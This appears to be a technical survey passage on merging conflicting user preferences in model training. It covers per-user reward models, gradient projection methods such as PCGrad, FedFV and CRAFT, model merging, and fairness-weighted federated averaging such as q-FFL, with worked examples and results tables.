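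When preferences conflict, max-min training can concentrate on a group that dislikes every available answer, because that group's score stays lowest. This happens even when a tiny gain for the group makes the answers much worse for everyone else. The groups' scores also need a common scale, but comparisons determine a group's scores only relative to how reliably its members choose, so a group of careless raters can look almost indifferent. A later section covers the same worst-case idea for parameter updates.

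### Scores that depend on the user

Fitting a complete reward model to each person would take far more ratings than most people provide. Researchers therefore assume that people differ in only a few ways. The shared part of the reward model learns these differences, and each user is then described by a few numbers. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several versions of this idea. In some, a user's reward is a weighted mixture of common components. In others, the user is represented as a point in a space of preferences and likes the responses closest to that point.

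Suitable data are scarce. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) tests such models on two datasets, one with 1,287 users who each had about six conversations, and another with around 3,750 comparisons per user but only 40 users. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests current reward models without this kind of adaptation on pairs of responses that are equal in general quality and differ only in whether they suit a particular user. It finds that the models struggle significantly to pick the one that suits the user.

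Most per-user methods also need a record of which ratings came from the same person, and some companies remove that record to protect privacy. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) introduced P3L, a method that can work without it. They tested it on simulated robots and vehicles, where people compare two recordings of behaviour.

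The method turns each recording $\tau$ into a list of numbers $\phi(\tau)$. For every comparison, it subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from the preferred recording's. It then finds the main directions $w_1, w_2, \ldots$ in which these differences vary. If some people want a robot arm to reach left and others want it to reach right, the differences spread out along a left–right line, even though nobody knows who gave which answer. The method keeps both ends of each line as separate directions.

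A new user then makes a few comparisons. Direction $i$ gets a weight

$$k_i \propto \exp\Big(\text{mean of } \log \sigma\big(w_i \cdot (\phi(\tau_{\text{preferred}}) - \phi(\tau_{\text{rejected}}))\big)\Big)$$

so directions that predict this person's choices count for more. The personal reward for a recording is $\sum_i k_i\, w_i \cdot \phi(\tau)$, and the robot trains on that reward.

The table compares P3L with a single reward model and with Variational Preference Learning (VPL), an earlier method that infers a hidden variable for each identified user. The first three rows show how often each method predicted which recording a user would prefer. The last two show how often a simulated kitchen robot then did the task its user wanted.

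| | Single reward model | VPL | P3L, users identified | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions, robot arm | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Predictions, kitchen with two tasks | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100% | 90.4% |
| Predictions, kitchen with four tasks | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| Robot's success, two tasks | 27% | 36% | 83% | 33% |
| Robot's success, four tasks | 0% | 10% | 66% | 5% |

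The anonymous version predicted preferences well, but the kitchen robot it trained was slightly less successful than the one trained with VPL, whose predictions were hardly better than guessing. A reward model can rank recordings correctly and still be a poor guide for learning new behaviour. With four tasks, the success rate was 66% when the training data showed who gave each rating and 5% when it didn't.

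The comparison may also overstate P3L's advantage, because Kalra and colleagues report that VPL's hidden variable sometimes stopped carrying any information about the user, which made VPL a weak baseline. Their simulated users each cared about only one goal, such as opening the microwave, while real people care about several things at once. They did not test language models, although P3L builds on a method other researchers developed for such models.

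Per-user rewards turn one conflict between users into many separate training problems. The developer then needs a way to give each user different behaviour, such as supplying the user's preferences as an input or training a personal adapter, which a later section covers.

### Whether to average preferences at all

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that averaging preferences is the wrong goal. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats, the trained model will be direct. Someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong for them on all three. Personalisation would help these users without making the model worse for anyone else. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% over non-personalised models on the LaMP benchmark.

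Some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. On 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses had majority support, so choosing a single winner would discard an answer that most of its judges accepted. One example is the year of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957 (Malaya) or 1963 (the wider federation).

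But the participants accepted 65% of the responses they saw. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-supported answers. The result shows that people often accept several answers, but it isn't evidence that they belong to camps with different views. This flexibility may make merging easier, because a developer who asks which answers people find acceptable, as well as which they like best, can look for a default that few users would object to.

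The main objection to learning from preferences, personal or averaged, is that people sometimes reward the wrong thing. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position* that models should meet a fixed minimum standard whatever users prefer. In their proposal, the goal is competence, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. They point out that people tend to reward agreement over correction, so a model trained on approval learns to flatter. They also cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that learned local preferences there might help people pay bribes.

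Two objections to this standard are that it reflects Western values and that nobody voted for it. Kazeev and Phan accept that they write from within a tradition, but reply that each part of the standard can be checked against something other than popularity. Factual claims can be compared with reality, advice with its results, and a model's stated confidence with its internal probabilities. On voting, they note that training on "human preferences" in practice means training on the preferences of whichever people the annotation budget happened to cover.

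The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Both want accuracy and safety to be the same for everyone, and both accept variation in tone, language and formality. Both would also let models adapt to users on some questions of value. Gârbacea would require safeguards such as openness and user control. Kazeev and Phan would allow it when no outside test can show that one answer is right and neither answer breaks the minimum standard, as with advice about how far to rely on family in old age.

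Gârbacea differs most from Kazeev and Phan over what should count as success. For Gârbacea, a model that doesn't adapt to its user has failed that user, whatever its test scores. Kazeev and Phan would judge a business plan by whether the business survives, even if the user would have preferred praise. On their view, a per-user reward model that predicts someone's ratings perfectly could still train the assistant to harm them. This is a serious problem for anyone who judges a merge by users' ratings alone. But results such as a business's survival take years to observe, and most conversations have no recorded result.

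It is also hard to keep personal taste out of a universal standard. Kazeev and Phan say models should follow local conventions on date formats, diet and similar matters, but they make an exception for Imperial units, which they call "an offense against science and common sense". They are presumably joking, but an American cook who asks for ounces would be right to object to that exception.

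## Averaging updates that pull in opposite directions

The server has to combine the users' updates regardless of how a developer settles disagreements about what the model should say. Federated averaging lowers the average loss but can raise the loss for some users, and a short calculation shows which ones.

### A test for who loses

The gradient $\nabla F_k(w)$ lists how fast user $k$'s loss rises as each parameter increases. One step of gradient descent moves the parameters the opposite way, so the user's update is $\Delta_k = -\eta \nabla F_k(w)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. If the server then moves the shared model by a small fraction $s$ of a merged update $m$, the user's loss becomes

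$$F_k(w + s\,m) \;\approx\; F_k(w) + s\,\nabla F_k(w)\cdot m \;=\; F_k(w) - \frac{s}{\eta}\,\Delta_k \cdot m$$

The inner product $\Delta_k \cdot m$ multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A small merged step lowers the user's loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if negative. To first order, the larger the inner product, the faster the loss falls.

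Two users' updates conflict when their inner product is negative, but averaging them can still help both users. For example, the updates $(1, 0)$ and $(-0.5, 1)$ have an inner product of $-0.5$. Their mean, $(0.25, 0.5)$, gives the users gains of 0.25 and 0.375, measured by its inner product with each user's update.

The mean can't harm everyone. With equal weights, the average of the users' gains is $m \cdot m$, the squared length of the mean update, which is never negative. For two users, the first one's gain is

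$$\Delta_1 \cdot m = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert\Delta_1\rVert^2 + \Delta_1\cdot\Delta_2\big)$$

An equal-weight average of two updates moves the model against the first only if the second is longer and points far enough in the opposite direction. Long updates therefore dominate the average. Users with more data often send longer updates because their devices take more training steps in each round. If the steps all point the same way, three times as many examples make an update about three times as long, in addition to any extra weight the average gives it for having more data.

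### Removing the conflict from two updates

Suppose user A sends $(1, 0)$ and user B sends $(-3, 1)$. The mean is $(-1, 0.5)$. A's gain is $-1$ and B's is 3.5, so the merged model gets worse for A.

Projection removes from each update the part that points against the other:

$$A' = A - \frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert B\rVert^2}\,B \qquad\qquad B' = B - \frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert^2}\,A$$

Here $A\cdot B = -3$, $\lVert B\rVert^2 = 10$ and $\lVert A\rVert^2 = 1$. That gives $A' = (0.1, 0.3)$ and $B' = (0, 1)$, whose mean is $(0.05, 0.65)$. Both users now gain, but B's gain falls from 3.5 to 0.5 and A's is only 0.05. Part of this drop in B's gain occurs because the merged update is shorter, so the table also shows the result after stretching it to the length of the plain mean. The last row uses a simpler fix, which scales both updates to the same length before averaging.

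| Merging rule | Merged update | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (−1, 0.5) | −1 | 3.5 |
| Projection | (0.05, 0.65) | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Projection, stretched | (0.09, 1.11) | 0.09 | 0.86 |
| Equal lengths, then mean, stretched | (0.18, 1.10) | 0.18 | 0.57 |

Among updates of a given length, the one in the direction of the mean has the highest average gain. Protecting A therefore makes B lose more than A gains, at least in the short term.

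### Projection with many users

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced this projection for networks that learn several tasks at once. For each task's gradient, the method, PCGrad, goes through the other tasks in random order and removes any part that conflicts with their original gradients. It then combines the adjusted gradients. PCGrad learned about 70% of the tasks in a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, while two standard ways of training a shared network learned fewer than half.

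"Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning" argues that conflicting gradients aren't harmful on their own, since averaging is the right way to lower the average loss. It attributes the damage to cases where one gradient is also much larger than another and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the task with the larger gradient less than the gradients predict, and hurts the other task more.

Projection never gives either of two users a negative first-order gain, but with three users it can, because removing one conflict may bring back another. For example, if the updates are $(1, 0, 0.1)$, $(-1, 1, 0.1)$ and $(-1, -1, 0.1)$, raising the third parameter would help all three users. But if the method projects against the first user's update before the others, the merged update is about $(-0.33, 0, 0.23)$ and the first user's gain is $-0.30$. If it projects against the first user's update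 last, all three gain slightly. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad depends on random ordering to work well, which suggests that removing the conflicting part isn't always correct.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, brought projection to federated learning and chose the order deliberately. Their method, FedFV, works as follows:

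1. Each selected client sends its update and its training loss.
2. The server sorts the clients from lowest loss to highest.
3. A chosen fraction of clients, those with the highest losses, keep their updates unchanged.
4. The server projects every other update against each update it conflicts with, in the sorted order. The worst-served clients come last, so later projections are less likely to undo their protection.
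5. The server averages the results, then projects the average against recent stored updates from clients who are absent from this round.
6. It rescales the merged update to the length of the plain mean.

FedFV was tested on CIFAR-10 photographs divided among 100 clients, with ten clients selected in each round. It raised mean accuracy from 46.9% with plain averaging to 50.4%, and accuracy for the worst-served 5% of clients from 19.8% to 32.2%. Without stored updates from absent clients, the best figures were 48.6% and 28.9%, so protecting those clients accounted for a good part of the improvement.

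Removing every conflict can reduce accuracy on the hardest class, as it did in a test with three clients who held pictures of shirts, pullovers and T-shirts. Shirts were the hardest, and plain averaging gave 64.3% accuracy on them, which FedFV with full projection lowered to 61.1%. When two of the three clients kept their original updates, accuracy on shirts rose to 77.9%, while average accuracy over the three clients hardly changed. The improvement came from projecting selectively in favour of the client who was doing badly.

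*Multi-dimensional Fair Federated Learning* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combines similar projections with limits on how differently the model may treat groups such as men and women. Clients also have to send statistics for each group, which reveals more about their data.

### CRAFT: agreement with every client

Wang, Liu and Thuerey (2026), in *CRAFT*, skip the sequence of projections and solve for an update that agrees with every participating client at once. In each round, the server:

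1. scales each client's update to length one and stacks the results as the rows of a table $U$;
2. gives each client a positive target $\rho_k$, normally its share of the round's training data;
3. takes the previous round's merged update, also scaled to length one, as a reference $r$;
4. finds the update closest to $r$ whose inner product with each row of $U$ equals that client's target.

The last step has a direct formula,

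$$m = r + U^{+}(\rho - U r)$$

where $\rho$ lists the targets and $U^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $U$, which gives the smallest correction that meets them all. The server does this separately for each layer of the network. Every target is positive, so if the server can meet them, no participating client's update conflicts with the merged one.

For users A and B with equal targets, CRAFT gives the same direction as the last row of the table above. In the three-user example it gives about $(-0.07, 0, 4.04)$, so it mostly changes the third parameter, which helps everyone. But this update is more than ten times as long as the plain mean, because the users agree on so little. The server would have to shrink it considerably for the first-order test to be reliable.

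The main tests used FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, and the 10-class and 100-class versions of the CIFAR photographs. The CIFAR clients had very different mixtures of classes. The first three rows of the table come from tests with 1,000 clients, and the last comes from a test with 100. Each cell compares plain averaging with CRAFT, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across clients, in percentage points.

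| Data and network | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst-served tenth (%) | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, small network | 57.0 → 70.6 | 30.5 → 47.4 | 13.6 → 11.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | 35.6 → 80.6 | 1.5 → 47.9 | 19.5 → 15.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-20 | 12.2 → 39.8 | 0 → 13.7 | 10.4 → 15.4 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 63.6 → 72.2 | 31.8 → 49.1 | 16.7 → 11.6 |

On CIFAR-100, the spread grew because plain averaging had left most clients with similarly poor results, near zero. FedFV did better than plain averaging on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, at 42.1%, but worse on FEMNIST, at 48.9%.

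The 45-point gain on CIFAR-10 partly reflects how badly plain averaging did with that network and so many clients. With the small convolutional network, the gain was 8.6 points. Averaging with momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates, matched CRAFT there for the worst-served tenth and had a slightly smaller spread. CRAFT also changes several things at once. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, accuracy was 52.5% with neither the reference nor the separate layers, 46.2% with only the reference, 69.8% with only the separate layers, and 80.6% with both. CRAFT doesn't rescale its update to the length of the mean, so some of the gain may come from its step size, although Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rates for every method.

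These figures don't follow individual clients, so we can't tell how many would have been better off with the plain mean.

CRAFT needs no extra communication, but the server must hold all the updates and compare every pair. With 100 clients, that takes about 10,000 multiplications per parameter, compared with 100 for a mean. At four bytes per number, the updates for a model with 10 million parameters would fill about four gigabytes, and a modern graphics processor could easily do the arithmetic. For a language model with 8 billion parameters, the updates would fill about 3.2 terabytes, so a developer would probably use adapters.

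Privacy may be a bigger obstacle, because many federated systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. PCGrad, FedFV and CRAFT all need the individual updates, and FedFV also stores old ones. Running the whole calculation on protected hardware, such as Google now uses, might solve this problem.

### Equal weights can do just as well

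A method that removes conflict may improve accuracy for some other reason. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, tested this with UPGrad, which replaces each update with the nearest one that conflicts with no user's update, then averages the results. They rescaled UPGrad's merged update to the length of the plain mean, so the two differed only in direction.

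With CIFAR-10 divided unevenly among 20 clients, UPGrad raised accuracy from 56.7% to 57.5%. The researchers also tested weighting all clients equally instead of by amount of data, ignoring conflicts between their updates. On the ten runs that can be compared directly, equal weighting gained 0.96 points and UPGrad gained 0.92. Rotating the mean update in a random direction, by the angle UPGrad would have rotated it, produced no detectable gain. UPGrad had been shifting weight towards clients with little data, which equal weighting also does.

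On photographs of cats and dogs, equal weights gained 1.37 points and UPGrad 0.52. UPGrad's gain there almost disappeared when the researchers stopped discarding a fifth of the training data. Its gain on CIFAR-10 disappeared when only half the clients took part in each round.

In another test, each of five clients had two classes that no other client had. In a typical round, 99% of pairs of clients had conflicting updates, but the mean update conflicted with at least one client's update in only 6% of rounds. UPGrad had no detectable effect on accuracy. Counting conflicts between pairs of users is therefore a poor way to tell whether merging harms anyone.

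Gwardys and colleagues didn't rerun CRAFT or FedFV, and their gains were much smaller than those CRAFT reported, so the study doesn't show that those methods are useless. But equal weighting takes almost no extra work and is worth trying first. In CRAFT's own tests, equal targets also beat data-weighted targets in five of six settings.

### Long training and noisy updates

The first-order test assumes that $\Delta_k$ points directly down user $k$'s loss, but devices usually take many steps before they send an update. Gwardys and colleagues measured the cosine between clients' updates and their true gradients (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). On the unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data, the typical cosine fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.28 by round 60.

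The guarantee then applies to the updates clients send rather than to their exact gradients. In the test with separate classes, UPGrad's merged step raised the client's loss in 24 of 60 cases, and a step 64 times smaller still raised it in 18. When clients sent their exact gradients instead, shrinking the step reduced the count from nine to zero. A smaller step therefore eliminates these increases only if the updates are accurate.

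UPGrad still reduced the harm from each step. With the unevenly divided data, it raised the loss of an average of 2.4 of the 20 clients per round, compared with 7.9 for the plain mean. But none of the improvements in fairness measures across clients was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests.

Random noise can also look like disagreement. Suppose all users of a model with 10,000 parameters should send the same update, but each user's small sample of data adds random noise ten times as long as that update. About 16% of pairs of updates would then have a negative inner product and appear to conflict. When Gwardys and colleagues gave their clients nearly the same mixture of classes, half of all pairs still conflicted, compared with only 60% when the mixtures were very different. Removing such apparent conflicts can discard useful information along with the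 noise.

To find out whether a merged step hurts a user, a developer should therefore apply it at the step size in use and measure that user's loss on fresh data. The inner product is best for deciding which updates to examine.

### Merging finished models

A developer can also wait until several copies of a model have finished training, then combine them once. Researchers call the difference between a trained copy and the original a task vector, $\tau_i = w_i - w_{\text{old}}$. The simplest method, task arithmetic, adds these up:

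$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{N} \tau_i$$

With $\alpha = 1/N$, this is a single round of averaging with equal weights, so the same conflicts occur. The task vectors come from long training, which makes the first-order test even less reliable.

A LoRA adapter stores its change as a product $BA$, so averaging the $B$ parts and the $A$ parts separately doesn't average the changes. For example, suppose one user's adapter has $B = 1$ and $A = 1$, and another's has $B = -1$ and $A = -1$. Both make the same change, $+1$, but averaging the parts gives $0 \times 0 = 0$. The server has to multiply out each product before averaging, and the result may no longer fit in an adapter of the original size.

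Several methods try to reduce interference between task vectors. TIES-Merging drops the smallest changes, then, for each parameter, keeps only the changes in the direction with the larger total. Without the dropping step, this turns the updates from users A and B into $(-3, 1)$, which is B's update. A's gain falls to $-3$, a loss three times as large as under the mean. DARE randomly drops changes and enlarges the rest.

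*CoMerge* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) merges five specialist versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learns how strongly to apply each one's changes. The specialists are for safety, following instructions, mathematics, coding and languages other than English. CoMerge keeps the largest 10% of each specialist's changes and gives each specialist a separate weight for each of 289 groups of parameters, 1,445 weights in total. To set these merging weights, it builds preference pairs using 1,000 prompts from each specialist's training data. In each pair, the preferred answer comes from the specialist and the rejected answer comes from a model merged by task arithmetic. Direct Preference Optimization then adjusts only these merging weights.

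CoMerge averaged 0.997 and task arithmetic 0.954, where 1 means the merged model does as well as the specialist. The largest improvement was in following instructions, from 0.869 to 0.995. In coding, CoMerge was slightly worse, at 1.005 to task arithmetic's 1.012. Once the preference data was available, finding the best weights took 38 minutes on one graphics processor. On the smaller Gemma-2-2b-it, CoMerge only matched the best earlier method.

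These methods mostly merge models trained for different tasks, not for different users. If one model specialises in coding and another in safety, the type of prompt usually indicates which one's behaviour is right. But two users may send the same prompt and want different answers. CoMerge would then have to treat both users' models as the expert on that prompt, and the preference pairs would push the weights in opposite directions.

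### When no small change helps everyone

Two users may compare the same two answers to the same prompt and choose differently. Under the usual preference loss, their gradients then point in exactly opposite directions in every layer of the model. If the model gives the first user's choice a probability of 80%, the second user's update is four times as large, because the model's prediction is further from that user's choice. Averaging the updates therefore moves the model towards the second user's choice. Projection cancels both updates, so the model continues to favour the first user's choice.

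More generally, if some weighted average of the updates, with every weight positive, comes to zero, no small change can lower everyone's loss, so projection can't find one. Yu and colleagues' proof for PCGrad includes this case. With two tasks and bowl-shaped losses, training ends either at the lowest average loss or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. If CRAFT can't meet all its targets, it returns the update that comes closest to meeting them, which may still harm someone.

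In large models, two users' updates are rarely exact opposites, because each update also reflects many other examples. CRAFT can therefore usually find an update that agrees with both overall. Each user's total loss may then fall because the model improves on those other examples, while its answer to the disputed prompt still moves towards one user and away from the other.

Refusing every change that harms someone favours the users whom the current model already suits. In the ten-user example where nine want 1 and one wants −1, projection would leave $w$ at 0. The tenth user would avoid a loss of 3.24, but the other nine would get no improvement.

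## Weighting updates to protect badly served users

When no change can help everyone, the developer has to decide how much each user's loss matters relative to others'. The merge weights determine this, even if no one chose them for that purpose. Weighting users by how much data they have favours heavy users, while weighting them equally favours what most people want. Other rules give more weight during training to users with high losses.

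In the table, $F_k$ is user $k$'s loss, $\bar F$ is the unweighted mean of the $K$ users' losses, and $p_k$ is a fixed starting weight, usually the user's share of the data. The last column gives the weight of each user's gradient in the server's step, found by differentiating the objective.

| Rule | What training minimises | User $k$'s weight |
|---|---|---|
| By data | $\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k$ | $n_k/n$ |
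| Equal | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_k F_k$ | $1/K$ |
| Worst case | $\max_k F_k$ | $\lambda_k$, which rises while the user's loss is high |
| q-FFL | $\sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1} F_k^{\,q+1}$ | $p_k F_k^{\,q}$ |
| Variance penalty | $\bar F + \frac{\mu}{2K}\sum_k (F_k - \bar F)^2$ | $\frac{1}{K}\big(1 + \mu(F_k - \bar F)\big)$ |

The numbers $q$ and $\mu$ set how strongly a rule favours users with high losses. At zero, both rules reduce to an ordinary average.

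In the ten-user example where nine want 0 and one wants 10, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Merged $w$ | Loss of each of the nine | Loss of the tenth user | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| q-FFL, $q = 1$ | 3.25 | 10.5 | 45.6 | 14.0 |
| Variance penalty, $\mu = 0.1$ | 3.57 | 12.8 | 41.3 | 15.6 |
| Worst case | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |

Moving from equal weights to worst-case protection lowers the tenth user's loss by 56 and raises the other nine users' losses by 216 in total. Weighting users by how much data they have gives the same model as equal weighting here, because everyone has the same amount. In the earlier variant where the tenth user has half of all the data, weighting by data gives the same model as worst-case protection, but it does so because of how much data that user has, regardless of how badly the model serves them.

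### Protecting whoever is worst off

Developers rarely know exactly whom a finished model will serve. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, imagine training data that come mostly from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users. Most people who will use the model own other phones, and only 5% of them are technical users. Weighting by data would fit the model to the wrong population. Mohri and colleagues therefore minimise the loss on the worst possible mixture of users:

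$$\min_w \max_{\lambda} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

The weights $\lambda_k$ can't be negative and must add up to one. The worst mixture puts all the weight on the user with the highest loss, so this is the worst-case rule in the table. MaxMin-RLHF applies the same idea to groups' reward models.

At each training step, the server moves the model to lower the weighted loss and raises each user's weight $\lambda_k$ by an amount proportional to their loss $F_k$. It then adjusts the weights so that they add up to one again. In the ten-user example, everyone starts with a weight of 0.1, and the losses at $w = 0$ are 0 for nine users and 100 for the tenth. With a step size of 0.001, the tenth user's weight rises by 0.1. The server then subtracts 0.01 from every weight, which leaves the tenth user with 0.19 and the others with 0.09 each. Training settles at $w = 5$, where the tenth user has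 half the total weight.

Mohri and colleagues tested the method on two or three groups at a time. In one test, a model used census data to predict who earned more than $50,000. Of its 32,561 training examples, 413 came from people with doctorates. Accuracy for that group rose from 69.6% to 71.5%, while overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. They also trained a language model on documents and conversations and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next word better. Perplexity improved from 97.0 to 86.3 on documents but worsened from 62.5 to 78.5 on conversations. On photographs of clothing, accuracy rose both for shirts, the hardest class, and overall, so protecting the worst-off group doesn't always lower the average.

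The rule suits a few large groups better than many individuals. Its guarantee for new data depends on how many examples the smallest group has, because training may put all the weight on that group. Mohri and colleagues recommend clustering users when there are many. Without clustering, the person with the highest loss among thousands may be someone whose few sentences are hard to predict.

### Adjusting the amount of protection

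q-FFL allows a compromise between the average and the worst case. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, adapted it from methods for sharing capacity in wireless networks. Each device sends its update $\Delta_k$ and its loss on the model it received, and the server computes

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{\sum_k F_k^{\,q}\, \Delta_k}{\sum_k \big(F_k^{\,q} + qL\,F_k^{\,q-1}\lVert \Delta_k\rVert^2\big)}$$

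Here $L$ is an estimate of how sharply the losses curve. With $q = 1$, a user whose loss is 4 has four times the weight of a user whose loss is 1, and with $q = 2$, sixteen times the weight. The second term in the denominator shortens the step, since raising losses to a power makes the objective steeper. The starting weights $p_k$ don't appear because the server selects devices with those probabilities. As $q$ grows, the result approaches worst-case protection. In the ten-user example, $q = 5$ gives $w = 4.5$.

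The table compares test accuracy with $q = 0$ and with the chosen $q$, in percent.

| Data | Chosen $q$ | Mean | Worst-served tenth | Best-served tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 |
| Tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 |
| Shakespeare's characters | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 |
| Artificial data | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 |

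The worst-served devices improved a lot, with little loss in the mean. However, the best $q$ ranged from 0.001 to 5, so a developer has to search for it. On the census data, q-FFL reached 74.4% accuracy for people with doctorates, compared with 73.0% for worst-case training, which directly targets the worst-off group.

Weighting devices equally gave more even accuracy than q-FFL on the training data but less even on the test data. Li and colleagues suggest that a fixed weight lets the model overfit to devices with very few examples, whereas q-FFL reduces a device's weight once its loss has fallen.

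### Penalising differences between users

A variance penalty targets unevenness directly, but it can give a user a negative weight, so that the server trains the model to do worse for that user. Under the formula in the first table, this happens when the user's loss is more than $1/\mu$ below the mean. The worst-case rule and q-FFL never do this, because their weights can't be negative.

With $q = 1$ and equal starting weights, q-FFL minimises

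$$\frac{1}{2K}\sum_k F_k^2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar F^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{Var}(F_k)$$

so it penalises the mean as well as the variance, and can't improve its score by making everyone worse. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *FAIRVAR*, study this connection and compare the methods experimentally. They also introduce FairGrad, which penalises differences between users' gradients instead of their losses.

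The 100-class CIFAR photographs were divided very unevenly among 100 clients, all of whom took part in every round. Plain averaging reached a mean accuracy of 67.0%, with a variance across clients of 0.88. The loss-variance penalty gave 66.5% and 0.81, and q-FFL gave 66.4% and 0.90, but these differences could be chance. Worst-case training did badly on both measures, with 57.5% and 4.94. The more exact version of FairGrad gave 69.2% and 0.79, a clear improvement in accuracy but not in evenness.

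FairGrad's gain probably doesn't come from settling disagreements in favour of badly served users. In the ten-user example, the differences between users' gradients are the same at every value of $w$, so the penalty has no effect and $w$ stays at 1.

### Newer methods that don't follow the highest loss

FeDABoost gives less weight to clients with high error. Kasthuri Arachchige, Boeva and Abghari (2025), in *FEDABOOST*, weight each client's model by

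$$\alpha_k = \ln\frac{1 - E_k}{E_k} + \ln(C_k - 1)$$

where $E_k$ is the locally trained model's error rate on the client's own validation data and $C_k$ is the client's number of classes. With ten classes, an error rate of 10% gives a weight of 4.4 and an error rate of 50% gives 2.2. The server ignores any client whose model does no better than guessing. To help weak clients catch up, the method makes their local training concentrate on difficult examples.

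The variance of clients' F1 scores was 24.4% lower than with plain averaging on handwritten digits and 5.88% lower on FEMNIST's handwritten characters. Median F1 rose from 0.813 to 0.852 on the digits and from 0.558 to 0.652 on FEMNIST. So performance can become more even without giving extra weight to high losses. But this rule would also reduce the influence of someone with an unusually hard task, and it would ignore that person if local training failed.

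*FedPCD* (Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri, 2026) starts from the plain average and, unlike the projection methods in the previous section, changes it only if some client would make too little progress. The server scales the average and every client's update to length one, then finds the direction closest to the average whose inner product with each client's update is at least $\tau$. This direction is the average plus extra amounts of the updates from clients who would otherwise fall short. FedPCD also protects clients who took part in the last ten rounds but are absent from the current one.

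The table shows results for CIFAR-10 photographs divided very unevenly among 100 clients, with 5% taking part in each round. The spread is again the standard deviation across clients. The FedPCD figures are the best across six values of $\tau$.

| Method | Mean accuracy (%) | Worst-served tenth (%) | Spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 48.1 | 18.7 | 19.6 |
| Worst case | 26.8 | 7.2 | 18.5 |
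| q-FFL | 50.6 | 24.0 | 17.2 |
| CRAFT | 65.1 | 32.0 | 15.5 |
| FedPCD | 71.9 | 52.9 | 10.1 |

FedPCD had the highest mean accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset, unevenness and participation, and the best result for the worst-served tenth of users in 17. It had some advantage because Irshaid and colleagues chose the best $\tau$ for each combination but chose the other methods' settings only once per dataset.

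The CIFAR-100 results show why equal accuracy across clients is a poor goal by itself. Worst-case training had the smallest spread in accuracy in all six settings, but its mean accuracy was between 5.6% and 14.6%, compared with 18.3% to 36.5% for the best method. In the most uneven setting, its accuracy for the worst-served tenth of clients was 0.0%, so it didn't help the clients it was meant to protect. Worst-case training did better in tests with a few groups, so it may not scale well to many clients who rarely take part.

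### Fairer training and more people who lose

In *Can Fair Federated Learning reduce the need for Personalisation?*, Iacob, Gusmão and Lane (2023) tested whether a fairer shared model leaves fewer users needing a personalised one, and found no benefit. They counted the clients for whom the shared model was less accurate than their local model. On Reddit posts, q-FFL changed the count from 53 to 50 out of about 18,500 clients. On FEMNIST, it raised the count from 16 to 39 of 350 writers. A similar method, which weights users by an exponential function of their loss, raised it to 56.

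On the same handwriting data, q-FFL improved the usual measures of fairness. Accuracy for the worst-served tenth of writers rose from 35.7% to 42.1% and the variance fell by a quarter, while mean accuracy rose from 75.3% to 76.6%. But the writers it hurt had good local models. For the tenth of writers who gained least from sharing, the shared model went from 2.7 points better than the local one to 14.8 points worse.

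Adapting the shared models to each client removed most of this harm. After each client retrained the top layer, 12 writers were still worse off with q-FFL and 17 with plain averaging. The average gain over local models was nearly the same, at 28.6 and 29.0 points, so fair training wasn't a clearly better starting point for personalisation. Training on the handwriting data was unstable at high values of $q$, and other settings might have caused less harm.

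Iacob and colleagues had more success when they trained each client's model partly to imitate the shared model during the second half of training. This reduced the number of Reddit users who lost from 53 to 27 and left the FEMNIST count at 16. Another version, which penalised changes to important parameters, raised the Reddit count to 108, so the approach's success depends heavily on the kind of penalty.

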